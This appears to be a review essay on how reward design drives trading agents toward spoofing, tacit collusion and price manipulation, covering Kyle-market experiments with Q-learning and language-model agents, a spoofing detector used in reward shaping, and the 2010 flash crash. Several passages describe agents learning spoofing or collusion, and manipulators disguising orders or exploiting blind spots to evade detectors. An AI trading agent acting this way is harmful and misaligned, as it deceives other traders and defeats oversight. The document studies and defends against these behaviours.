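An exchange's order book lists the orders waiting to trade. A limit order names a price and stays in the book until someone accepts it, while a market order trades immediately at the best available price. Traders can see most of the waiting orders and often treat them as a sign of supply and demand.

Suppose the lowest asking price for a share is $10.02 and a trader wants to buy 1,000 shares. The trader first places an order to sell 20,000 shares at $10.05, slightly more than buyers are currently willing to pay. Other sellers think there is a glut and lower their asking price to $9.98. The trader cancels the large order and buys 1,000 shares at $9.98, saving $40 at the sellers' expense. If cancelling is free, the main risks are a fine and the chance that someone accepts the fake order before the trader cancels it.

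A reward of profit minus an inventory penalty counts that $40 like any other gain. *Learning Unfair Trading* (Martínez-Miranda, McBurney and Howard, 2015) gives an early model of the consequences. A trader holds two kinds of contract in a rising market and moves around a small grid of possible portfolios. Most trades cost 1, and reaching the best portfolio earns 1. One square is out of reach because too few people are willing to trade, but the trader can move this obstacle by placing a fake order, which is called spoofing. From one starting square, the trader needs four steps to reach the goal honestly and two by spoofing. When the researchers calculated the policy with the highest return, spoofing was the best action, or tied for best, in most squares.

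Raising the cost of every manipulative action to 4.53, to represent a fine, left only honest trades optimal. Spoofing persisted when a fake order shifted the obstacle only half the time or one time in ten. Most of the remaining spoofing took the trader in the same direction as an honest trade would have, so this difference between the two remedies is less important than it looks. The same kind of model also favoured "pinging", in which a trader places orders and cancels them almost instantly to find large hidden orders. Pinging is controversial but not in itself illegal, and the reward doesn't distinguish it from honest trading either.

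The model explains why profit can favour spoofing, but the researchers chose a grid in which manipulation could be optimal, and they say it might not be in a more complex one. They also simulated trading on past stock-index prices, where spoofing earned an average of 7.68% over 92 days, compared with 6.85% for honest active trading and 5.83% for buying and holding. Past prices can't react to a fake order, so the extra profit must come from a reaction that the researchers assumed. The researcher David Byrd provided better evidence that profit alone can lead to spoofing when an agent he trained in a simulated market discovered the tactic by itself.

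### How the Kyle market works

Traders can collude by trading less aggressively, without the false signal that spoofing requires. The standard model for studying this is the Kyle market, which the economist Albert Kyle published in 1985. Each period has five steps.

1. Informed traders privately learn the asset's value v, measured from its average.
2. Each of them places an order of βv. The number β is the trader's intensity.
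3. Noise traders, who trade for reasons unrelated to the value, add a random order u.
4. A market maker sees only the total of all orders, y, and sets the price p = λy.
5. Each informed trader earns v − p on every unit ordered.

A bigger order earns the margin v − p on more units, but it also pushes the price towards v, which shrinks the margin on both that order and a rival's. Competing traders ignore the loss they cause each other, while a cartel takes it into account and trades less.

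*Is Anyone Enforcing the Cartel?* (Tran and Yu, 2026) gives exact benchmarks for this market. Market depth is the typical size of the noise orders relative to the variation in the asset's value. At a depth of 1, with two informed traders and λ held at its competitive value of about 0.47, the paper's formulas give these average profits.

| | A's intensity | B's intensity | A's profit | B's profit |
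|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both compete | 0.71 | 0.71 | 0.236 | 0.236 |
| Both hold back | 0.53 | 0.53 | 0.265 | 0.265 |
| A cheats while B holds back | 0.80 | 0.53 | 0.298 | 0.199 |

When the two traders compete, neither can gain by changing only its own order, so this is the Nash benchmark. The cartel earns 12.5% more. It also makes the price less informative, because its orders move the price only half of the way to the true value on average, compared with two thirds when the traders compete.

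The last row shows why a cartel needs enforcement. A gains 0.033 by cheating once. If B then competes forever, A loses 0.029 in every later period, a loss with a present value of 0.029 × γ/(1 − γ), where γ is A's discount factor. The loss outweighs the gain only when γ is above about 0.53. A trader that cares less about the future than that would cheat, and the cartel would end.

B also has to detect A's cheating to punish it, but B sees only the total order flow, not A's order. When v is one standard deviation above average, A's cheating adds 0.27 to the total, and the noise orders have a standard deviation of 1. If B punished A whenever the total was more than 1 above the expected level, it would punish an honest A 16% of the time and a cheating A only 23% of the time.

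### Two routes to high profit

In *AI-Powered Trading, Algorithmic Collusion, and Price Efficiency*, Dou, Goldstein and Ji (2025) replaced the informed traders in an extended Kyle market with Q-learning agents. Each agent remembers only the previous period's value and price. The market also contains investors who ignore news about the asset's value and buy more when the price is lower. The market maker balances pricing errors against the cost of holding inventory.

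The agents could not communicate, and each learned from its own profits. They still settled on orders that earned more than the competitive profit across a wide range of market conditions. Trading became less liquid, prices carried less information about the asset's value, and mispricing increased. Dou and colleagues describe the work as a qualitative proof of concept, so its main contribution is showing that this can happen and explaining how.

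Trading agents can earn high profits with a price-trigger strategy. They hold back as long as the price stays near the level they would expect if everyone were holding back. If the price moves far from that level, they trade aggressively, which lowers everyone's profit, including that of any agent that had stopped holding back. The agents learned this strategy when there was little noise and many investors ignored the news.

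According to Dou and colleagues, the collusive strategy works only if traders can detect cheating from the price and the price moves little enough against informed orders to leave a profit worth protecting. Both are possible only when there is little noise and the price is slow to reflect the asset's value, as it is when many investors ignore the news. Less noise alone doesn't make cheating easier to spot in the basic Kyle market. Tran and Yu prove that the price there becomes more sensitive to orders as noise falls, so informed traders shrink their orders in the same proportion.

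The other route is over-pruning, in which agents wrongly abandon aggressive orders after bad luck. In an invented example with exaggerated noise, an aggressive order earns 1.30 or −0.70 with equal probability, averaging 0.30. A cautious order earns 0.30 or 0.20, averaging 0.25. The agent starts with correct estimates of both averages and updates them by Q-learning with α = 0.15 and no weight on the future. One bad result lowers its estimate for the aggressive order from 0.30 to 0.15. The agent then switches to the cautious order, whose estimate can never fall below 0.20. Q-learning updates only the estimate for the action taken, so the agent never learns that 0.15 was too low unless it happens to try the aggressive order again.

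Good luck has only a temporary effect. If the aggressive order earns 1.30, the agent keeps using it, and its estimate for that order drifts back towards the average until a run of bad luck pushes it below the estimate for the cautious order. Agents therefore end up trading cautiously, as cartel members would, without any threat of punishment. Dou and colleagues call this collusion through "artificial stupidity".

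| | Price-trigger strategy | Over-pruning |
|---|---|---|
| Effect of less noise | More collusive profit | Less |
| Effect of a higher discount factor | More collusive profit | Little change |
| Who mainly pays | Investors who ignore the news | Noise traders |

All the agents in these simulations used the same algorithm with the same settings. Dou and colleagues argue that real firms might also keep using similar, basic algorithms, because an upgrade by one would push the others to upgrade until nobody made much money. This is the weakest part of their case, because each firm would have to turn down an upgrade that would pay in the short run. A firm would do that only if it expected its rivals to respond, which is the same problem any cartel has to solve.

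### Whether this is collusion

According to the paper's abstract, the agents sustain collusive profits "without agreement, communication, or intent". Brown (2025), in *Wharton’s Collusion Paper Is Just How Markets Work*, objects that collusion by definition requires a secret agreement. He counts 322 uses of the word and its variants in 44 pages.

Brown is right about the everyday meaning, and competition law also targets agreements between people. But tacit collusion, as economists use the term, requires only that fear of punishment keeps profits high. Price-trigger strategies meet that definition, while over-pruning involves no punishment, so his complaint about it holds under the economists' definition too.

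Whatever the behavior is called, other traders who rely on prices are worse off if those prices carry less information, whether the cause is a threat or a learning error. But the distinction does affect what a court could do and what an engineer would need to change.

### Forcing an agent to cheat

No agent cheats in a stable cartel, so profits alone can't show whether the agents would punish cheating. Tran and Yu test this by forcing one agent to cheat.

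1. Run the market until it has a history, then save its state.
2. Copy the market and its agents, including their memories and the random draws still to come. Left alone, the copy and the original would continue in nearly the same way.
3. In the copy, force one agent to cheat for one period, for instance by cutting its price by 10%.
4. Let both versions continue, and measure how differently the rival behaves in the copy.
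5. Add up the cheat's profits over the next several periods to see whether cheating paid.

Suppose two firms both charge $1.81, and the forced cut lowers one firm's price to $1.63. If the rival drops to $1.63 in the next period of the copy but stays at $1.81 in the original, its response is 1, meaning it fully matched the cut.

Even a firm that cared only about today's profit would lower its price after a competitor's price cut. In the pricing game that Tran and Yu use, such a firm would match 29% to 44% of the cut, so only a larger response counts as punishment. In the trading market, any lasting response to a single past order would be suspicious, so the baseline is zero. The researchers also ran the test on agents they had told to punish, and it detected the punishment when traders could see each other's orders. When agents could see only the total order flow, the test couldn't reliably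 detect punishment even in agents told to punish.

Q-learning agents in the pricing game punished a rival that was forced to cut its price. They cut their own prices by 1.3 times as much, and the rival lost money. However, in a related test they also cut prices after a rival raised its price, so they were reacting to any departure from routine, not just to undercutting.

In trading, the results mostly pointed to over-pruning. Tran and Yu measure restraint with an index that is 0 at the competitive outcome and 1 at the cartel outcome. Q-learning traders reached 0.86, but when one trader cheated, its rivals did not respond at all, and a trader that cheated once gained 23% of one period's competitive profit. A Q-learner with no rival to collude with also traded too cautiously.

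The researchers then changed the learning rule so that after each period the agent updated its estimate for every order it could have placed, not just the one it placed. The index fell to −0.10, meaning the market was slightly more competitive than the Nash benchmark. This is strong evidence that a learning error caused the high profits in this market.

They also tested Q-learners in the low-noise market where Dou and colleagues had reported price-trigger strategies. Rivals responded to cheating, but too weakly to make it unprofitable. Still, the cheat gained only about 1% of a period's competitive profit, so the response may have come close to deterring it. The audit supports the claim that there are two mechanisms, but its evidence for the price-trigger mechanism is weaker than the original paper's.

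### What language-model agents learned

Tran and Yu also trained small language models to set prices, rewarding each answer according to the profit that followed. The table gives results for the smallest model, Qwen3-0.6B, after training against three kinds of rival. In each test, they paired the trained model with a copy of itself. On the price index, 0 is the competitive price and 1 is the monopoly price.

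| Rival during training | Price index | Profit (competitive = 1) | Response to a 10% cut | Gain from the cut, as a share of one period's competitive profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A copy of itself | 0.06 | 1.05 | 0.00 | −8% |
| A firm that copies the agent's last price | 1.17 | 1.50 | 0.00 | +39% |
| A firm that often undercuts | 1.16 | 1.49 | 1.00 | −18% |

An agent trained against a rival that copied its prices learned not to cut them, because the rival matched every cut. The rival never cut first, so the agent never learned to respond to cuts. Two such agents charge high prices because of this training, but neither would match a cut, so a competitor that undercut them would keep the gain. An agent trained against a rival that undercut it learned to match cuts, so when two copies of it compete, each deters the other from cutting its high price.

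An observer who saw only prices and profits couldn't distinguish these last two pairs. The reward was the same in all three cases, but the training rival's behaviour differed, so a firm could make its pricing agent more or less collusive without changing the objective.

The enforcement was fragile and appeared in only four of nine training runs against the undercutter. In re-tests, price cuts of up to 5% were still profitable even when the rival matched them, while cuts of 20% lost money. No language model learned to start the price war that would have deterred the undercutter and earned more. In each of the nine runs, the model tried it only 5 to 23 times in about 40,000 opportunities, too rarely to learn that it worked. Q-learners, which try every price, learned the price war in 49 of 50 runs but needed 30 times as much experience.

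Language models that received instructions but no training rarely punished cheating. Traders showed a statistically significant response to it in 2 of 140 tests, no more than chance would produce. When the researchers let one model's traders exchange messages, about 80% of the relevant messages proposed acting together, but none contained a threat and no trader responded to cheating. These traders discussed agreement without colluding, which is the reverse of Brown's puzzle.

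GPT-5.2, an OpenAI model, was the exception among pricing agents because it matched a 10% price cut in full, though it reached cartel-like prices in only two of eight sessions. Tran and Yu recreated one of those two sessions with the same price history and written plan, which said to match cuts. They changed only the sentence stating the goal, from long-run profit to profit in the current period. The model then matched only 40% of a cut, about what a firm would do if it weren't trying to punish the cut. This is the most direct evidence here that the objective itself can determine whether an agent punishes price cuts, but it comes from four forced cuts in a single session.

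### Why the cause decides the remedy

Lowering the agent's discount factor had different effects in three of Tran and Yu's experiments. It is an obvious remedy because a cartel depends on fear of future punishment. In each row, 0 is the competitive outcome and 1 is the cartel or monopoly outcome.

| Agent | Index when the future counts | Index when only the present counts |
|---|---|---|
| Language-model pricing agent, trained against a copycat | 1.17 | 0.02 |
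| Language-model trader, trained against copies of itself | 1.18 | 1.18 |
| Q-learning trader | 0.86 | 1.24 |

The pricing agent charged high prices because it had learned to expect its rival to match any cut. When future profits did not count, it undercut its rival until the price was competitive. A larger model gave similar results in training, but when paired with itself, it drove prices below the competitive level whatever its discount factor (the weight it gave to future profits).

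The discount factor made no difference to the language-model trader because the agent wasn't responding to its rival. It had learned to order exactly the value in its instructions, which is an intensity of 1. At a market depth of 2, this looks like collusion, because the competitive intensity is 1.41 and the cartel's is 1.06. At a depth of 1, the same intensity is far more aggressive than competitive trading. Changing the units or instructions would affect the agent's behavior more than changing its reward.

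The Q-learning trader over-prunes because of how it handles noisy results. In Tran and Yu's tests, this error was larger when the trader gave less weight to the future (a lower discount factor). Dou and colleagues found that the discount factor had little effect, so the two papers disagree about the size of the effect. Neither paper suggests that a short horizon would reduce over-pruning.

The learning rule that also updates the agent's estimates for orders it didn't place does reduce the error. A simulator can easily calculate what those orders would have earned, but a real firm would have to estimate how the price would have moved, and a poor estimate could introduce a new bias. A smaller α also reduces the error, because a single bad result then has less influence.

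Over-pruning is therefore poor evidence for the first premise, because the harm comes from pursuing profit badly. A better profit-maximiser would trade more aggressively. Over-pruning also gives the firm a selfish reason to fix its own agent, since one cheat gained 23% of a period's profit. With price triggers and spoofing, by contrast, the agent pursues profit competently, and the profit depends on harming others.

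According to Dou and colleagues, reducing noise would weaken over-pruning but could make price-trigger strategies easier to sustain. A market regulator who saw only unusually high profits wouldn't know which effect to expect.

### What simulated markets leave out

The Kyle market has no order book. Everyone submits one order and every order trades, so an agent can't spoof, whatever its reward. Tran and Yu note that their version also leaves out inventories, multiple assets and traders with different time horizons. In their main experiments the price rule is fixed, so a cartel's extra profit comes from the market maker. A real market maker would adjust its prices and pass on some of that loss. Noise traders in the model keep trading however much they lose, and no new firm can enter when profits are high.

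Tran and Yu also trained only small language models, with at most 4 billion parameters, and tested few of the more capable models. They caution that the absence of punishment in most of their tests doesn't show that deployed trading systems are safe. We also can't tell from the simulations how often real systems manipulate or collude. That requires evidence from real markets, such as petrol-station prices and the 2010 stock-market crash.

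More realistic simulators can at least let prices react to individual orders. *When AI Trading Agents Compete* (Jafree, Jain and Firoozye, 2025) trained a market maker in a simulated order book where each trade makes further trades more likely. The other trader split a large order into small, regular pieces, which tends to push the price in a predictable direction. The researchers told the agent when this was happening and whether the trader was buying or selling.

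With training, the market-making agent learned to profit from the price movement. The researchers found that its higher profits did not necessarily make the other trader's large order much more expensive to complete. A market maker also gives people someone to trade with, and that benefit can offset part of what other traders lose to it. So even when an agent learns to exploit another trader's behaviour, its profit is not a reliable measure of the harm it does.

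## Changing the reward of a trading agent

An obvious way to discourage spoofing is to reduce a trading agent's reward whenever any of its profit appears to come from spoofing. Byrd (2022) tested this in *Learning Not to Spoof*.

### Training an agent not to spoof

A record of orders doesn't show whether a trader intended to cancel them, so Byrd needed software that could recognise spoofing from behaviour. He wrote a program that spoofs, ran it in a simulated stock market with about 1,000 other artificial traders, and divided each trader's orders and cancellations into sequences of twenty. He then trained a neural network to distinguish the spoofer's sequences from the other traders'. This detector, Θ, gives each sequence a score from 0 (normal) to 1 (spoofing). It made 37 mistakes on about 520,000 new sequences.

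Byrd then replaced the spoofer with a Q-learning agent whose reward was its trading profit minus a small charge for each message to the exchange. The agent could buy or sell immediately, place a bid slightly below the market price, or cancel its waiting orders. This was the agent from the previous section that discovered spoofing by itself.

He tried two ways of using the detector to prevent this. The first is reward shaping. When the agent closes a position at a profit r, its reward is only

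r′ = r(1 − Θ)

If the detector gives the agent's last twenty actions a score of 0.8, a $1,000 profit counts as $200. Losses still count in full.

The second method, action reranking, changes how the agent chooses actions but not its reward. The agent normally picks actions at random, with probabilities proportional to e^Q, where Q is the return it expects from each action. Reranking replaces Q with Q(1 − Θ), calculating Θ as if the agent had already taken the action. Suppose the agent expects a return of 3 from placing a fake bid and 1 from doing nothing. Without reranking, it places the bid 88% of the time. If Θ is 0.9 for the bid and 0 for doing nothing, reranking reduces this to 33%.

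| Agent | Mean daily profit | Mean detector score | Mean daily loss of each order-book trader |
|---|---|---|---|
| Profit only | $61,764 | 0.755 | $756,587 |
| Shaped reward | $19,987 | 0.072 | $86,130 |
| Reranked actions | $21,871 | 0.043 | $83,964 |
| Unable to spoof | $405 | 0.000 | $1,776 |

The order-book traders in the last column predict prices from waiting orders, so fake orders can mislead them. The column excludes the fastest of these traders, whose results Byrd reports separately. The agent in the bottom row could buy and sell but could not place waiting orders or cancel orders.

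Neither method rules spoofing out. If an honest trade earns $100 and a spoofed one earns $1,000, the shaped reward is still higher for spoofing until the detector's score reaches 0.9. With reranking, even a score of 1 only reduces Q(1 − Θ) to zero, so the agent in the example would still place the fake bid 27% of the time. If the agent expects an action to lose money, a higher detector score makes that action more likely, because multiplying a negative Q by 1 − Θ brings it closer to zero.

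### How much profit was lost and how much harm was left

Byrd reports that the two guided agents kept 30–40% of the spoofing profit. He compares them with an unconstrained agent that placed orders for 2,500 shares. With orders of 1,500 shares, that agent earned much more, $120,997 a day, and the guided agents earned less than a fifth of that. A firm willing to spoof would choose the most profitable order size, so more than 80% is probably a better estimate of the share of profit it would give up, unless the guided agents would also earn more with smaller orders.

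However, profit from misleading people is not part of a trading agent's legitimate job. The guided agents earned about fifty times as much as the agent that could not spoof. They also avoided the unconstrained agent's rare but catastrophic losses, which Byrd suspects occurred when other traders accepted its fake orders. A cautious firm might give up some average profit to avoid such losses.

Each of the slower order-book traders still lost about $84,000–86,000 a day when trading alongside a guided agent, nearly fifty times as much as alongside the agent that couldn't spoof. This increase is also a reason for suspicion. The fastest order-book trader went from a daily profit of $2,123 to a loss of $11,000–12,000. Guidance removed almost 90% of the harm that the unconstrained agent did to the slower traders, but the detector score of 0.043 doesn't show how much harm remained.

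The guided agents may have kept spoofing in ways the detector missed. Byrd had trained it on variations of a single hand-written strategy, and its only inputs were whether each action was an order or a cancellation and whether it was to buy or sell. He left out price and size because they hadn't improved its accuracy against that strategy. The guided agents couldn't exploit their omission, because he had fixed the size of their waiting orders and how far below the market price they placed them. But they could still have learned a sequence of orders and cancellations that misled people without resembling the original strategy, which would be an example of Goodhart's law. Byrd acknowledges that guidance can only inhibit what the detector recognises, and he equates spoofing with a high score from the detector.

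A more innocent explanation is that large waiting orders influence other traders even when the agent is willing to let them trade. The agent that couldn't spoof placed no waiting orders, so the comparison doesn't separate honest orders from fake ones. One way to test this would be to hide the guided agent's waiting orders from other traders. If its profit then fell to a few hundred dollars, nearly all of it must have come from their reactions to those orders.

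Most of the money that order-book traders lost went to the 1,000 traders who ignored the order book. Multiplying the reported averages per trader by the number of traders shows that the ten order-book traders together lost about $768,000 a day when trading alongside the reranked agent, which earned only $22,000. The agent's profit therefore understates its effect on the market, and a fine equal to that profit would cover only about 3% of the order-book traders' losses.

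### Manipulation that a detector misses

Wang and Wellman (2020), in *Market Manipulation*, study an opponent that adapts to the detector. One program rewrites a manipulator's orders to look like a normal trader's but still manipulate the market. A second program learns to tell the rewritten orders from a normal trader's, and a market simulator measures how well the manipulation still works. In their experiments, the rewritten orders imitated a market maker's pattern of quotes and looked quite different from the original strategy. Wang and Wellman suggest training better detectors on these disguised orders.

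*The Agentic Regulator* (2025) gives a more optimistic account, in which the manipulator eventually had to become an honest market maker to escape detection. Both accounts could be right, since a perfect imitation of an honest trader would no longer manipulate anyone. But this holds only if the detector checks everything that makes an order misleading. If it ignores size, a manipulator can imitate an honest trader in every other respect and still place enormous fake orders.

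Several agents could also spoof together. One might place fake sell orders while another buys at the lower price, so that neither agent's record looks like spoofing on its own. Byrd's detector examines one agent at a time and could miss this. *The Agentic Regulator* proposes a detector that combines the orders of the whole firm. The firm could use it to check agents before deploying them and while they trade. The detector could still miss agents at different firms that spoof together.

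Speed is probably not the main obstacle. *Learning the Spoofability of Limit Order Books With Interpretable Probabilistic Neural Networks* (2025) describes a rule for cryptocurrency exchanges that checks each order in under 100 microseconds. It calculates whether a trader could lower their expected costs by placing the order as a spoof, given the order's size and its distance from the current price. This would close two of the gaps in Byrd's detector, though the paper concentrates on a simple strategy of placing one large order.

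An agent can also manipulate prices without fake orders. Tsaknaki, Macrì and Lillo (2026), in *Can Reinforcement Learning Efficiently Discover Price Manipulation?*, study a market where a large order moves the price less per share than a small one. Suppose buying one share raises the price by 1 cent and selling four at once lowers it by only 2. A trader buys eight shares one at a time and then sells them in two blocks of four. The purchases raise the price by 8 cents, but the first block lowers it by only 2, so the second block sells at 6 cents above the starting price. If trading costs total 20 cents, the trader makes 8 cents. If the first block had lowered the price by 4 cents, in proportion to its size, the trader would have broken even.

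Tsaknaki and colleagues trained a reinforcement-learning agent in a market of this kind without telling it how orders affect prices. When prices were moderately volatile, the agent found profitable manipulation even with little training data, and did better than a conventional method that knew the correct formula but had to estimate its parameters. The conventional method did better when prices were calm, and neither succeeded when they were very volatile. They conclude that designers need to choose rewards carefully. A spoofing penalty would not help here because every order is real and trades. The designer would need a separate term for the agent's effect on the price. This raises the earlier problem that an agent also has to consider that effect to trade well.

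### Penalties for risk

Firms already adjust their agents' rewards for their own protection, as with the inventory penalty in the first section. Fernández Vicente tested a more flexible version,

reward = R − k|R| × (inventory ÷ limit)

where R is the agent's profit after costs and k is the strength of the penalty. The limit is half the number of shares the agent could buy with its cash, so a richer agent may hold more. Beyond the limit, the penalty stops growing. At k = 0.2, an agent holding half its limit loses 10% of its reward for a profitable step. At k = 5, holding more than a fifth of the limit turns a profitable step into a negative reward.

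In simulated two-hour sessions, the agent with no penalty earned a return of 24.5%. A light penalty (k = 0.2) raised the return to 28.1%, while k = 0.5 lowered it to 15.3% and k = 1 to 1.7%. The benefit of the light penalty could partly be luck in training, because the return doesn't fall smoothly as k rises and was back up to 5.6% at k = 1.5. The large drop under heavier penalties is much clearer.

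Those penalties also led the market maker to quote wider spreads and trade less, so others paid more to trade with it and had fewer opportunities to do so. A reward that makes an agent safer for its owner can make it less useful to the market. An inventory penalty also doesn't discourage spoofing, because a spoofer doesn't want its fake orders filled, and unfilled orders don't add to its inventory.

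Spooner and Savani (2020), in *Robust Market Making via Adversarial Reinforcement Learning*, trained a market maker to avoid risk without adding a penalty or other special term to its reward. They trained it against an opponent that made its environment harder. It performed better than conventionally trained agents whether or not the opponent was present in the test. As with the pricing agents in the previous section, the training conditions changed the behaviour.

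### Rewarding a contribution to the market

A more ambitious approach pays the agent for what it adds to the whole market. Its difference reward is

D = G(z) − G(z without agent i)

where G measures something the designer wants from the market, z is what everyone did, and the second term is what would have happened without agent i. This removes the incentive for the spoof in the earlier example, where a trader gained $40 at the sellers' expense. If G is everyone's combined profit, the spoof adds 40 and subtracts 40, so it brings no reward. No detector is necessary, but the designer has to know what everyone gained and lost.

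*Multiagent Reinforcement Learning for Liquidity Games* (Vidler and Kaminka, 2026) applies the idea to liquidity, the ease with which people can trade. The simulation pairs 1,300 bond traders at random in each of 10,000 rounds. Each trader states how many bonds they want to trade, and G is the total number traded across the market. Under the partial-fill rule, a pair trades the smaller of the two amounts, while the exact-match rule lets them trade only if the amounts are equal.

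Traders would learn very little if each were rewarded for the market's total volume, because one trader's choice hardly affects the result of 650 simultaneous trades. The difference reward isolates the effect of that choice. If one trader offers 10 bonds and the other 6, they trade 6, and each gets a reward of 6 because neither could have traded without the other. With partial fills, Q-learning agents with this reward produced more trading than agents rewarded for total volume or by a "local" formula. With exact matching, agents with the difference reward completed about 70% of their trades.

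These results support difference rewards less strongly than they seem to. With partial fills, an agent's difference reward is the number of bonds it trades, so calculating it requires no information about the wider market. The local reward is twice the quantity traded minus the quantity offered, so it penalises an agent for offering more than its partner accepts, which leads to smaller offers. When trades had to match exactly, the difference and local rewards performed almost identically.

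The comparison with agents that didn't learn is also unfair. A "greedy" trader always offers everything it has, which produces the most trading possible when orders can be partly filled. But Vidler and Kaminka subtracted 20% of any excess offer from the greedy traders' recorded volume. Without that deduction, no learning agent could have beaten the greedy traders.

The simulation also has no prices, so an agent can never lose money by trading more. A real bond dealer that tried to maximise its volume could do so by selling bonds at a loss. Vidler and Kaminka acknowledge the lack of prices and plan to add trading costs and inventories that carry over between rounds.

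A firm earns its own profit, not the value of a more liquid market, so an agent that maximised even a well-designed difference reward D could cost its owner money. An exchange could pay firms for their contributions, but those contributions can add up to more than the total benefit. In the example, the pair traded 6 bonds, but their rewards add up to 12. To set the payments, the exchange would also need an estimate of how the market would have behaved without each firm, and firms would have good reason to dispute that estimate.

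### Rewarding a rival's losses

Other traders might also benefit if market makers competed harder. Wang, Ventre and Polukarov (2025), in *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Market Making*, gave three agents different rewards and paired each with the same profit-seeking rival, called A. The self-interested agent earned reward for its own profit minus an inventory penalty. The competitive agent's reward was A's reward with the sign reversed, so it gained only when A lost. The mixed agent's reward was

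ω × (own reward) − (1 − ω) × (A's reward) − c(ω − 0.5)²

where c is a constant and the agent itself chooses ω, the weight on its own reward, between 0 and 1.

| A's opponent | A's profit | Opponent's profit | Average spread |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 506 | – | 4.96 |
| Self-interested | 193 | 275 | 4.62 |
| Competitive | 81 | 261 | 4.01 |
| Mixed | 172 | 285 | 4.63 |

The competitive agent took trade from A by quoting much better prices. It earned only 5% less than the self-interested agent, even though its reward ignored its own profit. The average spread understates how much other traders gained, because they did most of their business with the cheaper market maker. Weighted by each agent's share of trades, the spread fell 27%, from about 4.5 with the self-interested agent to 3.3 with the competitive one.

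Wang and colleagues nevertheless prefer the mixed agent, which they call more sustainable because it takes less profit from its rivals. This helps the rivals, but customers paid almost the same spread as with the self-interested agent. They also describe the mixed agent as adaptive, yet it chose nearly the same weight against A (0.697) as against a different opponent (0.695). The formula pushes ω above 0.5 whenever the two agents' rewards add up to more than zero, so a weight near 0.7 is little evidence of how the agent responds to opponents.

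The competitive reward could also do damage the experiment didn't measure. If it drove A out of business, the survivor would face less pressure to keep its spread narrow. In the experiment, A couldn't adapt, because the researchers had fixed its strategy beforehand. No agent could spoof or move the price, because a random process set it. Wang and colleagues suggest this is probably why they found no collusion.

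### Changing how agents learn

Sometimes the problem is how an agent learns rather than its reward. The economists John Asker, Chaim Fershtman and Ariel Pakes compared pricing agents with the same reward but different learning methods. Some learned only from the price they had charged. Others also learned from what each alternative price would have earned, much like the change that ended over-pruning in Tran and Yu's Kyle market. When the agents gave no weight to future profit, those that learned only from the price they had charged could end up close to the monopoly price, while those that also learned from the alternatives charged competitive prices.

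An engineer who blamed high prices on the profit reward might add a penalty that made the agent trade worse, when more accurate learning would have solved the problem. But more accurate learning doesn't discourage spoofing. An agent that calculates the profit from every possible order, including fake ones, will learn sooner that fake orders are profitable.

### Changing the market's rules

An exchange can make spoofing less profitable without access to anyone's reward function. Fake orders work only if other traders see them and react, so the exchange can hide part of the order book. Wang, Vorobeychik and Wellman (2018), in *A Cloaking Mechanism to Mitigate Market Manipulation*, tested this against spoofers that probed the market to uncover the hidden part, and found that the effort and risk of probing outweighed the gains. However, hiding orders also deprives honest traders of information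 they would have used.

A batch auction goes further by collecting orders for a short period, perhaps a fraction of a second, and then executing them together at a single price. If nobody can see the orders beforehand, a trader who submits a fake order to sell 20,000 shares and then withdraws it misleads no one. The order can affect the price only if it stays in the auction, where it may trade. If the exchange shows orders while it collects them, it also has to restrict late cancellations, or a spoofer could withdraw an order just before the auction closes.

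With rules like these, an agent rewarded only for profit gains little by learning to spoof. The exchange doesn't need to trust each firm to modify its own agent, because the rules also apply to firms that would refuse to adopt a shaped reward. But the rules don't prevent every kind of harm. The Kyle market is a simple batch auction, with one price for all the orders in each period, and the Q-learning agents there still earned more than the competitive profit.

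## Evidence from trading, pricing and brokerage systems in use

Real markets provide some evidence of what happens when software follows a badly chosen objective, but hardly any about whether a different objective would have done less harm. In the cases below, people changed a rule, a product or a screen, or watched what happened without changing anything. Nobody in these cases randomly assigned different rewards to live trading agents and compared the results.

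### The sell program of 6 May 2010

On the afternoon of 6 May 2010, American share prices collapsed and recovered within minutes. The main indices were already down more than 4% when they fell another 5–6%, according to the official summary reproduced in Can Turtles Fly's *Flash Crash report released* (2010). The summary comes from *Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010* (2010), by staff of the CFTC and SEC, the US futures and securities regulators. One large sale is central to their account of the crash.

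A mutual fund company wanted to hedge shares it owned by selling 75,000 E-Mini contracts (futures on the S&P 500 share index) worth about $4.1 billion. At 2:32 p.m. it started a program that aimed to sell at 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, "without regard to price or time", according to passages quoted by TraderPlanet. The program didn't learn, but its target used volume as a proxy for how much selling the market could absorb.

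The proxy failed when high-frequency traders began buying contracts and quickly reselling them to one another, which the regulators called a "hot-potato" effect in a passage quoted by Mother Jones (2010). Each resale added to volume without adding anyone who wanted to keep the contract. Suppose, as a simplified example, that other business produces 10,000 trades a minute and that fast traders resell each contract the program sells n times. The program's selling rate q then settles where

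q = 0.09 × [10,000 + (1 + n)q]

With no reselling, the program sells about 990 contracts a minute. With five resales it sells about 1,960, and with ten it sells 90,000. With eleven, the program's own sales push it to sell ever faster, so the rate never stabilizes.

The real program sold about 35,000 contracts in the 13 minutes before 2:45 p.m., or about 2,700 a minute. The price of the E-Mini fell by more than 5% in the last four and a half of those minutes. A sale of this size would usually have taken five hours, according to Posner's *SEC/CFTC Report on Market Crash*, but this one took 20 minutes.

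It is less clear how much of the crash the program caused. It had sold fewer than half of its contracts when prices hit bottom, so it must have sold the other 40,000 or so while prices were recovering. The program followed the same instruction during the fall and the recovery. The change between them was that the futures exchange's software automatically paused trading for five seconds, which gave buyers time to return.

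A second possible cause emerged in 2015, when US prosecutors charged Navinder Sarao, a trader working from London, with spoofing the same contracts that day. He pleaded guilty the following year. But he had switched off his spoofing program shortly before the steepest part of the fall, so his orders don't fully explain it either.

A price limit in the sell program would probably have slowed the selling. It might also have been better for the fund company, which was selling into a falling market. The crash is good evidence that volume was a poor proxy, but there is no way to test how much a better instruction would have helped.

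### Nasdaq's learned waiting time

Nasdaq, the American stock exchange, uses reinforcement learning with a published objective. Its Midpoint Extended Life Order, or M-ELO, is for investors who care more about a fair price than about speed. Other traders can't see the order, and it trades halfway between the best bid and the best ask. It can trade only after a waiting time, which helps slower investors avoid traders reacting to a price change that has just begun.

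Nasdaq set the wait at half a second in 2018 and cut it to 10 milliseconds in 2020. In 2022 it proposed letting a learning agent choose the wait for each stock, normally between 0.25 and 2.5 milliseconds. Every 30 seconds the agent uses 142 inputs to decide whether to keep the wait the same or change it by 0.25 or 0.5 milliseconds.

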